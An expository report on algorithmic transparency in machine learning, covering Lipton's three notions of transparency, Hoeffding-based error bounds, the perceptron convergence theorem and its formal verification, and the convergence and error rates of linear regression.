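# Algorithmic transparency: provable error bounds and convergence guarantees for learning algorithms

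## What it means to understand a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a procedure that turns data into a model. For example, a bank might give a learner the records of past borrowers, each a list of numbers (income, debts, late payments) with a label, repaid or defaulted. The learner produces a model, a formula or program that predicts the label for the next applicant. People can try to understand the model, for instance by asking why it predicted that an applicant would default. They can also ask whether the learner's training will settle on an answer, whether a second run would produce the same model, and how often that model will be wrong about borrowers who were not in the records. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the learner well enough to prove answers to questions like these.

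The two most important kinds of proof are convergence guarantees and error bounds. A convergence guarantee is a proof that training approaches a specified kind of result, and ideally it also gives the rate. An error bound is a proved upper limit on how often the model will err on new examples, and it usually holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Some learning algorithms in everyday use have both, but others, including several of the most successful, have them only in part or under conditions that real training does not meet.

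### Lipton's three notions of transparency

The term "algorithmic transparency" in this sense goes back to Zachary Lipton, who arrived at it by disputing the popular claim that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He made this criticism in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay he wrote for KDnuggets in 2015 as a doctoral student. His example of a simple model is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network stacks many layers of such units. Lipton pointed out that a logistic regression with a million inputs is hardly readable either, and that its weights can mislead. In a model that predicts diabetes, one would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight, but if blood glucose is also an input, training will shift the weight to that better predictor.

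Lipton then suggested another possible meaning of "interpretable". Someone might understand the algorithm that produced a model without knowing how the model works inside. That person could perhaps say conclusively whether the model is the best in its class, and might know in advance how well it will generalise to new examples. Lipton thought linear models were clearly better understood, at least on optimisation. He conceded that hardly anyone outside machine learning means this by interpretability. The people who demand interpretability are mostly users of a deployed system who want to know what is happening in the model.

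A year later, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) named the idea "algorithmic transparency" and presented it alongside two other notions of transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but limited human patience keeps the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is automatically simulatable. A deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

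*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A decision tree is decomposable if each branching point corresponds to a plain description, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is above 150. Lipton warned that these intuitive meanings can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

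*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the learning algorithm. Lipton's example was linear models, where mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface, a landscape in which each location is one setting of the model's weights and the height is the error at that setting. For these models, he wrote, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet. This matters for systems that retrain themselves automatically on new data with no expert watching, because the proof gives some confidence that the next run will work. In deep learning, by contrast, the optimisation methods plainly worked, but nobody understood how or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* keeps the passage almost unchanged.

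Lipton noted that humans have none of these forms of transparency. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, but only after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the diagnosis. This is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to rely on what they cannot inspect, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know whether tonight's automatic retraining will work, because doctors are not retrained overnight on unchecked data.

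The three notions can conflict. Neural networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, whose meaning is clear. To match their accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily engineered that they no longer have a clear meaning. Lipton argued that choosing between the two models therefore often means choosing between algorithmic transparency and decomposability.

### Other uses of the term

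Some later writers use Lipton's terms with different meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019), a survey of some 400 contributions, treats his three notions as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. The survey keeps his example of the linear error surface, but it defines algorithmic transparency in terms of the model instead of the learning algorithm, as the user's ability to follow how the model gets from an input to an output. Its main condition is that the model be fully explorable through mathematical analysis.

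In their table of model types, a linear regression counts as simulatable if a person can read its variables and the interactions between them are few. As the variables and interactions multiply, it becomes only decomposable, and once they are too complex to analyse without mathematical tools, it is only algorithmically transparent. The last label therefore describes a model that is no longer simulatable or decomposable. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, generalised additive models and Bayesian models can all meet at least one of the three standards. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network meet none of them.

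The cross against support vector machines conflicts with Lipton's test. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. Its predictions can be hard to read, but it would pass Lipton's test because its training problem has a form for which convergence is provable. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues sided with Lipton the same year in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019). They counted kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines, as algorithmically transparent because the solution is the unique answer to a convex optimisation problem and anyone can reproduce it. They added that shortcuts such as stopping early or approximating the matrices can reduce this transparency. For neural networks, they noted that the training procedure is easy to write down, but people set its controls by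 rule of thumb and the error surface has several low points, so another run may well end at a different solution.

The nesting also fails under Lipton's definition. A neural network with three units is easy to simulate by hand, but that doesn't prove that training would find good weights for it.

Definitions of algorithmic transparency that concern only the learning algorithm can differ in how much they require. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, required being able to trace what the algorithm does at each step and understand how it converges, but not understanding the finished model. His example of an algorithm that meets this condition was ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear regression. *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean the understandability of the training algorithm, a standard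 that a clear textbook description might meet without any theorem.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) describe two more senses of algorithmic transparency in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*. The first comes from policy debates and is a duty to show legislators, operators, users and other affected people the factors that determine an algorithm's decision. The second is their own formal condition, from the theory of computation. A digital computer handles a number such as π through a sequence of fractions that approximate it, and many sequences approximate the same number. An implementation is transparent if its answer depends only on the number, not on which sequence represents it. They prove that a transparent implementation on a digital computer exists exactly when the function is computable in a standard technical sense. This theorem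 concerns whether a machine can compute a given function, and it gives no bound on how often a model trained from examples will err.

From here on, this report uses "algorithmic transparency" in Lipton's sense. His 2015 essay asks whether the model is the best in its class and how it will generalise. Both questions must be stated more precisely before anyone can prove an answer.

### The vocabulary of the proofs

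A *hypothesis class* is the set of models that a learner can output. For logistic regression on 100 inputs, it contains one model for every setting of the weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a predicted quantity such as a price, a common loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

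*Training error* is the average loss on the training examples. *True error* is the expected loss on a new example. For a model f, a loss ℓ and training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), they are

training error: Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

true error: R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution that produces the examples. Anyone can compute the training error. Nobody can compute the true error, because nobody knows the distribution, and the whole business of error bounds is to limit it from what people can see. The true error minus the training error is the *generalisation gap*.

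Almost every such bound assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that each comes from the same fixed distribution and none influences another. Repeated rolls of one die satisfy this assumption, but a shop's sales over a year may not if customers' tastes change.

Most modern training works by *gradient descent*. The gradient of the training error is the direction, in the space of weights, in which the error rises fastest. The algorithm starts from some setting w, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

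w ← w − η · ∇Rₙ(w)

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. *Stochastic* gradient descent estimates the gradient from one example (or a few) at a time, which makes each step cheaper and noisier. Where the procedure ends up depends on the landscape. If the loss is *convex*, shaped like a bowl, every local minimum is a global minimum, and a walker who keeps going downhill cannot get trapped in the wrong valley. On other landscapes the most that a proof can usually offer is arrival at a *stationary point*, a place where the gradient is zero. That could be the lowest point, a shallow dip or a mountain pass.

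### Three sources of error

A model can be wrong for unrelated reasons, and a guarantee against one of them may be no help with the others. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separated the reasons by comparing four predictors:

- f\*, the best predictor of any kind, which still errs where the data are inherently noisy;
- f_F, the model with the lowest true error in the hypothesis class F;
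- fₙ, the model in F with the lowest training error;
- f̂, the model that the optimiser actually delivers, whose training error may exceed that of fₙ by up to some tolerance ρ.

The excess error of the delivered model then splits into three differences:

R(f̂) − R(f\*) = [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(fₙ) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(fₙ)]

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random draw of the training set. The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which arises when the class cannot express the right answer. If healthy and sick patients lie inside and outside a circle on a chart, no straight line will separate them, however much data one collects. The middle bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because the model that looks best on a finite sample need not be the best overall. The last bracket is the *optimisation error*, which comes from stopping short of the minimum. Kakade,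 in the lecture slides *Optimization for Big data*, attributes the three errors to the choice of class, having only n samples, and the computation needed to find an exact minimiser.

Lipton's 2015 question of whether a model is the best in its class on the training data concerns optimisation error, which convergence guarantees address. His question of how the model will generalise concerns estimation error, which bounds on the generalisation gap address. Neither kind of guarantee covers approximation error. A learner can therefore be fully transparent in Lipton's sense and still produce a poor model, because it may provably find the best model in a class that contains no good ones.

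Splitting error into approximation error and estimation error also shows how requiring interpretability can affect accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats this requirement as a restriction to a smaller class of models. The smaller class cannot have a lower approximation error, because the larger class contains every model in it. Its total error may still be lower, because a smaller class generally has a lower estimation error.

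Bottou and Bousquet studied another trade-off, between statistics and computing time. When data are scarce and computing is plentiful, one can run the optimiser until ρ is negligible, and only approximation and estimation matter. When data are plentiful and time is short, optimising precisely can be a poor use of that time. For a convex loss, they compared ordinary gradient descent, which needs on the order of log(1/ρ) steps but reads all n examples at each one, with stochastic gradient descent, which needs on the order of 1/ρ steps but reads only one example at each, so its total work does not depend on n. A convergence rate alone is a poor guide to which learner to use, because they found that the stochastic algorithms were the worst optimisers of those they compared but generalised best for a fixed amount of computing.

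### Error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest error bounds rely on one inequality from probability theory, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995.

Take one classifier, fixed in advance, and test it on n fresh i.i.d. examples. Write down 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. The average of these numbers is the observed error, and the expected value of that average is the true error. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general statement for a sum of independent variables, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ: the probability that the sum differs from its expectation by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ−aᵢ)²). Here every range has length 1, so the denominator is n. An average that is off by ε means a sum that is off by t = nε. Substituting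 gives

P(|observed error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 3.69 and ε is about 0.0136. If the classifier made mistakes on 5% of the test examples, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most about 6.4%. Halving ε requires four times as many examples.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For a classifier whose true error is around 5%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 0.0043, less than a third as wide. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold for every possible true error, including 50%, where the observed error varies most. The bound also holds exactly at any sample size.

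This bound does not apply, though, to a classifier that someone selected by its score on the same examples. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every classifier has a true error of exactly 0.5, and take 1,000 classifiers with unrelated predictions. On 10,000 examples, each classifier's observed error will typically be within about 0.005 of 0.5, but the lowest of the 1,000 will be near 0.484. That gap of 0.016 exceeds the 0.0136 bound for a single classifier only because the classifier was chosen by its score.

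The repair is to demand that the bound hold for all the candidates at once. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. For k classifiers, then,

P(some classifier's gap is ε or more) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

and at 95% confidence

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this gives 0.0230. Because it covers every classifier in the class, it covers whichever one the learner selects, by whatever method. The number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, so the price of choice rises slowly at first:

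| Hypothesis class | Margin at 95%, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 classifier | 0.014 |
| 1,000 classifiers | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 classifiers | 0.030 |
| All settings of 100 weights, 32 bits each | 0.33 |
| All settings of 1,000 weights, 32 bits each | 1.05 |

The lower rows count every model that a computer could store. A hundred 32-bit weights give 2³²⁰⁰ candidates, and the margin is already wide. With a thousand weights, the margin exceeds 1. Since no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time, the bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. Counting bits is crude, but better arguments give bounds of a similar form. Bottou and Bousquet cite a standard result that, for classes with d continuous weights, the expected size of the largest gap is at most a constant times √(d/n). They call the resulting rate pessimistic in many important cases and then discuss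 faster rates that need stronger assumptions.

The finite-class bound also joins up with the three sources of error. Suppose that no classifier in the class has a gap larger than ε, and that the optimiser stops within ρ of the lowest training error. The delivered model's true error is at most its training error plus ε. That training error is at most ρ above the training error of f_F, the best model in the class, which in turn is at most ε above f_F's true error. Adding up,

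R(f̂) ≤ R(f_F) + 2ε + ρ

With a thousand classifiers and 10,000 examples, the error of the learner's choice exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most 0.046 plus the optimisation error ρ. A convergence guarantee limits ρ, and a generalisation bound limits ε. Neither limits R(f_F), the error of the best classifier in the class, which depends on the class itself.

### Before training and after it

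The margins of 0.014 and 0.023 look like two versions of one result, but they become available at different times and support different claims.

The margin of 0.023 depends on the size of the class, the number of examples and the confidence level, so it can be computed before training starts. For i.i.d. examples from any distribution, the gap between training error and true error will stay below 0.023 with 95% probability. The margin does not limit the training error itself. If the selected model gets 40% of its training examples wrong, the bound implies only that the true error is at most about 42%. Guaranteeing a low true error in advance also requires a proof that training will reach a low training error, and such proofs generally depend on further assumptions about the data.

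The margin of 0.014 comes from testing a finished model on examples held back from training. The calculation requires no knowledge of the learner and is the same for a linear model, a neural network or a person sorting photographs by hand. This makes the held-out test very useful, but it also means that passing it is no evidence of algorithmic transparency. Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee. If a team tries 1,000 versions on one test set and reports the best, it is again selecting from 1,000 candidates, and the correct margin is again 0.023.

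Some guarantees fall between these. A researcher can compute a bound from the trained weights, and it may be far tighter than any bound available before training. But it applies only to that model, so each new run of the same learner needs its own calculation.

Both simple bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples. In Lipton's example of product recommendation, new products appear and preferences shift, but a test on last year's customers bounds the error only for customers like them. When the shop retrains on recent sales, the old test result applies to a model no longer in use, so the shop has to hold back new examples and test again. The finite-class margin carries over to the new model without a new test, provided the recent sales are an i.i.d. sample of future customers.

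## The perceptron: a proof that mistakes stop

Every error bound in the previous section assumes i.i.d. examples, and the bounds that cover a learner's choice of model weaken as the hypothesis class grows. The perceptron's guarantee depends on neither the distribution nor the number of weights, and it can be proved in a few lines. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957. He later called it "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", but people have used it for pattern recognition.

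### The update rule

A perceptron holds one weight for each input. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. Training starts with every weight at zero and takes the examples one at a time. After a correct prediction the weights stay as they are. After a mistake on an example x with label y, the learner changes them by the rule

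w ← w + y·x

so it adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1. A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The learner goes through the training set again and again until it completes a pass without a mistake.

Take three examples: A = (1, 0) with label +1, B = (2, 2) with label −1, and C = (0, −1) with label +1.

| Pass | Example | Score | Result | Weights afterwards |
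|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (+1) | 0 | mistake | (1, 0) |
| 1 | B (−1) | 2 | mistake | (−1, −2) |
| 1 | C (+1) | 2 | correct | (−1, −2) |
| 2 | A (+1) | −1 | mistake | (0, −2) |
| 2 | B (−1) | −4 | correct | (0, −2) |
| 2 | C (+1) | 2 | correct | (0, −2) |
| 3 | A (+1) | 0 | mistake | (1, −2) |
| 3 | B (−1) | −2 | correct | (1, −2) |
| 3 | C (+1) | 2 | correct | (1, −2) |

In a fourth pass the perceptron predicts all three examples correctly, and training ends. The correction for B in the first pass made the prediction for A wrong, and A then needed two more corrections. With thousands of examples, it is far from obvious that corrections will ever stop making other predictions wrong.

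The boundary between the two predictions here always runs through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input lets the boundary shift, and the weight on that constant is called the bias.

### The convergence theorem

The standard proof is Albert Novikoff's, from 1962. Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, credit Seymour Papert (1961) and then Hans-Dieter Block (1962) with the first proofs. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) mentions many proofs before Novikoff's and calls his the cleanest. Novikoff's proof was probably one of the first results in learning theory to use the idea of a margin, according to *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013).

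Suppose no input is longer than R and some unit vector u separates the classes with margin γ, meaning that y(u·x) ≥ γ > 0 for every example (x, y). Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

The learner never has access to u, which appears only in the proof. The proof follows two quantities as the mistakes accumulate. One is the alignment w·u, which measures how far the weights point in the direction of the separator. A correction adds y·x to w, so it adds y(u·x) to the alignment, and that is at least γ. After k mistakes,

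w·u ≥ kγ

The other quantity is the length of w. A correction changes its square to

|w + y·x|² = |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|²

The middle term is zero or negative, because the learner makes a correction only when the score has the wrong sign or is zero. The last term is at most R². After k mistakes, therefore,

|w|² ≤ kR²

Since u has length 1, the alignment cannot exceed the length of w. Putting the inequalities together gives

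kγ ≤ w·u ≤ |w| ≤ √k · R

and dividing by √k·γ and squaring gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

The alignment grows at least in proportion to the number of mistakes, but the length grows at most with the square root of that number, so with enough mistakes the alignment would exceed the length. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the alignment is at least 10 after 100 mistakes and the length is at most 10. A 101st mistake would require an alignment of at least 10.1 in a vector no longer than 10.05, which is impossible.

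For the three examples above, R² is 8 and the best possible margin is about 0.555, so the limit is 26 mistakes. The learner made four. The limit is loose here because the proof allows the weight vector to have a length of 5.7 after four mistakes, but its actual length was 2.2.

Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake, so the theorem also limits the number of passes to (R/γ)² + 1. Neither the number of examples nor the number of inputs appears in the limit, though adding inputs can change R and γ. A thousand 32-bit weights were enough to make the previous section's counting bound vacuous, but with R = 1 and γ = 0.1 the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes whether it has a thousand weights or a billion. Theorists still use the result for this reason. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) uses it as a lemma and notes that the independence from dimension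 is important to its main argument.

### No assumption about where the data come from

The proof doesn't use probability. The limit on mistakes holds even if an opponent chooses each example after inspecting the current weights, provided that one separator with margin γ fits every example. A shop whose customers' tastes change might still meet this condition if the same rule stayed correct for both old and new customers.

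The theorem limits the total number of mistakes over the whole sequence, but not when they happen. A learner with a limit of 100 could make 99 mistakes among its first thousand examples and the last one a year later. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the current weights will do well on the next example.

### From a mistake bound to an error bound

That conclusion again requires the i.i.d. assumption. Freund and Schapire (1998), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, use a conversion by David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth. Given m training examples and a new input to classify, the conversion picks a random integer r between 0 and m, trains on only the first r examples in a single pass, and predicts with the resulting weights.

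The new example then plays the part of example r + 1 in a random sequence of m + 1 examples. Because the examples are i.i.d., it is no harder or easier than the one that would otherwise have stood there. Averaged over all choices of r, the chance of a mistake is the expected number of mistakes in the whole sequence divided by its length:

expected error ≤ E[mistakes on m + 1 examples] / (m + 1)

With at most 100 mistakes and 9,999 training examples, the expected error is at most 1%. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m, whereas Hoeffding's margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. The bound applies to the average over possible training sets, so an unlucky training set could give a worse classifier.

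Predicting with a randomly chosen set of weights is awkward, so Freund and Schapire let all the weight vectors from the pass vote, counting each vote in proportion to the number of examples that vector lasted. The combined prediction can be wrong only when at least half of the weighted votes are wrong, so the bound doubles to 2%. They tested this "voted perceptron" on images of handwritten digits, where it came close to the accuracy of support vector machines with much less computation. Further passes through the data kept improving its accuracy. Their analysis covers only a single pass, and they wrote that they had no theoretical explanation for the improvement.

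Most users simply keep the final weights. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already bounded the average error of that classifier, but a bound of the best possible order that holds with high probability came much later, from Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*. Their argument starts from the fact that the final weights depend only on the examples that triggered corrections. If one deletes any of the others and trains again, the same classifier comes out. Those other examples therefore serve almost as a held-out test set, and the classifier gets all of them right. If the learner makes M mistakes in total before it stops, and M is less than n/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

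true error ≤ 2/(n − 2M) · [M·ln 4 + ln((M + 1)(M + 2)/δ)]

For M = 100, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3.1%. Anyone can count M during training, so the calculation doesn't require the margin.

### What remains unknown before training

The limit of (R/γ)² is useful in advance only to someone who knows γ, and finding γ means finding a good separator, which is the learner's own task. The margin can also be tiny. Murphy and colleagues ran the perceptron on a public dataset of sonar readings from rocks and metal cylinders, with 208 examples and 60 inputs. The classes are separable, so the learner did stop, as guaranteed, but only after 275,227 passes. That means it made more than 275,000 mistakes, and Hanneke and Kontorovich's error bound would need fewer than 104 to be useful.

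Adding a bias raises the limit on mistakes because the appended 1 lengthens every input. Hanneke and Kontorovich give the limit with a bias as (R² + 1)/γ², which is 200 for R = 1 and γ = 0.1.

If any separator with a positive margin exists, infinitely many do, and the perceptron returns an arbitrary one that depends on the order of the examples, according to course notes from Oregon State University. With the three examples above, training in the order C, A, B ends with weights (1, −3) instead of (1, −2). Both settings classify A, B and C correctly, but they classify a new input at (5, 2) differently. The perceptron therefore only partly matches Lipton's example of provable convergence to a unique solution, because it converges but its solution isn't unique. Support vector machines remove the ambiguity by choosing the separator with the widest margin, which is unique.

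### XOR and the book *Perceptrons*

When no separator exists, the updates cannot stop, because the learner stops only when it has found one. The smallest well-known case is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the label is +1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A linear classifier with weights a and b and bias c would need

- c < 0 for the input (0, 0);
- a + c > 0 and b + c > 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1);
- a + b + c < 0 for (1, 1).

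Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0. Subtracting the last one leaves c > 0, which contradicts the first.

If the perceptron takes the inputs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), it gets all four wrong. Its weights, with the bias last, go from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and back to (0, 0, 0), so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

On other inseparable data, the weights follow a less regular path but still stay bounded. Block and Levin proved this result, now called the perceptron cycling theorem. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) extends it to a wider family of update rules that tolerate errors in choosing the next correction. But bounded weights don't help a user who is waiting for training to finish, since a long run might mean that no separator exists or that the margin is very small.

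Mistakes in a single pass can still be bounded when a few examples violate the margin γ. Freund and Schapire measure how far each example falls short of the margin and define D as the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. The limit on mistakes becomes ((R + D)/γ)². If R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 25 examples lie 0.1 on the wrong side of the boundary, each falls short by 0.2, so D = 1 and the limit rises from 100 to 400. Their proof gives every example an extra input of its own, which makes the data separable without changing any of the learner's predictions. On repeated passes the same shortfalls count again and D keeps growing, so this bound does not rule out updates that never stop.

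XOR is often associated with *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Their theorems concern machines with a layer of fixed detectors between the raw image and the trained weights. They proved that such a machine can compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even) only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. XOR is parity with two points. They also proved that recognising whether a figure is connected requires detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows. These results concern approximation error and do not affect the convergence theorem.

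Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several trained layers share these limits. They knew that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. They doubted that anyone could train such networks usefully, but this was a conjecture, and later work is evidence against it. The Oregon State notes repeat the common story that the book stopped perceptron research for 30 years. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert replied that progress had already virtually halted for lack of adequate theory.

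### Checking the proof and the program by machine

Murphy and colleagues wrote a perceptron in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal argument, and report the first mechanically verified proof of its convergence. They proved that the program returns an answer after a finite number of passes on any linearly separable training set, and that any answer it returns classifies the whole training set correctly. Coq generally requires programs that are certain to end, so theirs takes a maximum number of passes, called "fuel", as an extra input. Computing enough fuel beforehand would require first deciding whether the data are separable. The version they ran has unlimited fuel and loops forever on inseparable data.

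*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) uses another proof assistant, Isabelle, to verify a perceptron written as ordinary loops and assignments. Its theorem includes the explicit limit of (R/γ)² updates, with the bias counted in R. Verifying a loop requires stating facts that remain true after every pass, which here include Novikoff's two inequalities, on the alignment and the length of the weights. The tool reduced the problem to 11 proof obligations and proved eight of them automatically. The development takes 208 lines.

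Novikoff's theorem was never in serious doubt, so this work is useful mainly for verifying the code. A programmer can implement a correct theorem incorrectly, for instance by stopping before the last full pass or by accepting examples that lie exactly on the boundary. The verified programs rule out these errors, but both proofs assume exact arithmetic, and most software rounds its numbers. On the sonar data, Murphy and colleagues' fastest verified program took 2.14 hours. An ordinary C++ version with rounded numbers finished in 49 seconds, but its weights misclassified two of the 208 examples, although the theorem guarantees zero errors. The researchers knew of no convergence proof, even on paper, that allows for rounding.

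As a practical compromise, they trained with the fast program and passed its weights to a small verified checker, which took 0.3 seconds on the sonar data. Any weights the checker accepts are certain to separate the training set. But the certificate covers only those weights, and there is no proof that the fast program's next run will end.

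## Linear regression: a unique solution and a known rate

According to Lipton, a linear model, unlike the perceptron, should reach a unique solution every time. Linear regression with the squared loss is the easiest case for testing this claim, because a few lines of algebra describe its training exactly.

### The shape of the error surface

Take n examples with d features each. Write the inputs as a table X, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, and the labels as a list y. A model with weights w predicts Xw, and its training error is

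Rₙ(w) = (1/2n) · |Xw − y|²

where the factor of ½ only tidies the derivatives. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n, and the second derivatives form the matrix

H = XᵀX/n

which records how sharply the surface curves. In a direction v of length 1 the curvature is |Xv|²/n. A square cannot be negative, so the surface never bends downwards, and it has the shape of a bowl. Neither the weights nor the labels appear in H. The curvature is therefore the same everywhere on the surface, and anyone can compute it from the inputs before training.

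A bowl in d dimensions has d perpendicular axes, which are the eigenvectors of H, and the curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of H. If all d curvatures are positive, the bowl has exactly one lowest point, w\*. When the features are unrelated, each axis corresponds to one feature, and the curvature along it is that feature's average squared value. The curvature is therefore around 1 for a feature with values around 1, and around 0.01 for a feature with values around 0.1.

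### Why gradient descent converges, and how fast

The gradient is zero at w\*, so at any other point w it equals H(w − w\*). One step of gradient descent with step size η (the learning rate) therefore gives

w_new − w\* = (I − ηH)(w − w\*)

Along an axis with curvature λ, the step multiplies the distance to w\* by 1 − ηλ. That distance shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that η must be below 2/λ. The most sharply curved axis sets the tightest limit, so gradient descent converges from every starting point exactly when

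η < 2/λ_max

With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the limit is 2:

| Step size | Multiplier, curvature 1 | Multiplier, curvature 0.01 | Steps to cut the distance a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | about 460 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.981 | about 240 |
| 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.980 | about 230 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.979 | never |

At a step size of 1, the error in the steep direction reaches zero after one step, and the error in the shallow direction shrinks by 1% a step. At 2.1, the shallow error still shrinks, but each step overshoots in the steep direction by more than the last, and after 100 steps the error there is nearly 14,000 times its initial size.

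The *condition number*, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature, λ_max, to the smallest. With a step size of 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the distance to the solution along the slowest direction by 1 − 1/κ, so reducing that distance by a factor of A takes about κ·ln A steps. Here κ and A are both 100, and ln 100 is about 4.6, which gives about 460 steps.

A large condition number can result from the choice of units. Multiplying the smaller feature by 10 makes both curvatures 1, and then a single step of size 1 reaches the solution. Rescaling doesn't help when two features nearly duplicate each other. If both have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, the curvatures are 1.98 and 0.02, and κ is 99 in any units that keep the features equal in size.

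Unlike the perceptron's margin, none of this requires a guess about the answer. Finding a safe step size doesn't even require computing eigenvalues, because the curvatures add up to the average squared length of the inputs, so λ_max cannot exceed that average.

### The error on new examples

The convergence guarantee bounds the optimisation error, but bounding the estimation error requires an assumption about the labels. The standard assumption is that each label equals x·β, for some true weights β, plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². No model can then have an expected squared error below σ², so the goal is to bound how far the fitted model's expected squared error exceeds σ².

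The fitted predictions Xw\* are the projection of y onto the d-dimensional space of predictions that a linear model can make. The true values Xβ already lie in that space, so the fit reproduces them exactly and adds the projection of the noise. Noise in n examples has n components, each with variance σ², and the projection keeps d of them. The total squared error that this causes is σ²d on average, and dividing by the number of examples gives

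excess error = σ²d/n

This is exact for fresh labels at the same inputs, but the excess is larger for new inputs. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives it as σ²d/(n − d − 1) when the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero. The paper also proves that, whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an expected excess below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for all possible true weights.

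Suppose a model predicts house prices from 10 features, and the noise has a standard deviation of £20,000. With prices measured in thousands of pounds, the noise variance σ² is 400.

| Examples | σ²d/n | Excess for bell-curve inputs | Root-mean-square error on new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4.04 | £20,100 |
| 50 | 80 | 103 | £22,400 |
| 20 | 200 | 444 | £29,100 |
| 12 | 333 | 4,000 | £66,300 |

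Estimating the weights from a thousand sales adds about £100 to the unavoidable error. The simple formula is wrong by a factor of 12 when there are only 12 sales.

The fit absorbs a share d/n of the noise, so the average squared training error falls below σ², to σ²(1 − d/n). With 50 examples, it is 320, while the true error is about 503. Since d and n are known, dividing the training error by 1 − d/n gives an estimate of σ², which one can use to estimate the excess error without a held-out test.

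The d/n rate is much better than the √(d/n) that holds for general classes with d weights, but it is an average over training sets, not a bound that holds with 95% probability. Mourtada warns that little can be inferred from the average about unlucky cases, and that least squares may do badly when the noise is heavy-tailed. The rate also requires inputs that vary enough. If a feature applies to only 1% of borrowers, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and then that feature's weight can't be estimated from the data. Mourtada shows that for such inputs, no method can guarantee any finite expected excess error if the true weights can be arbitrarily large.

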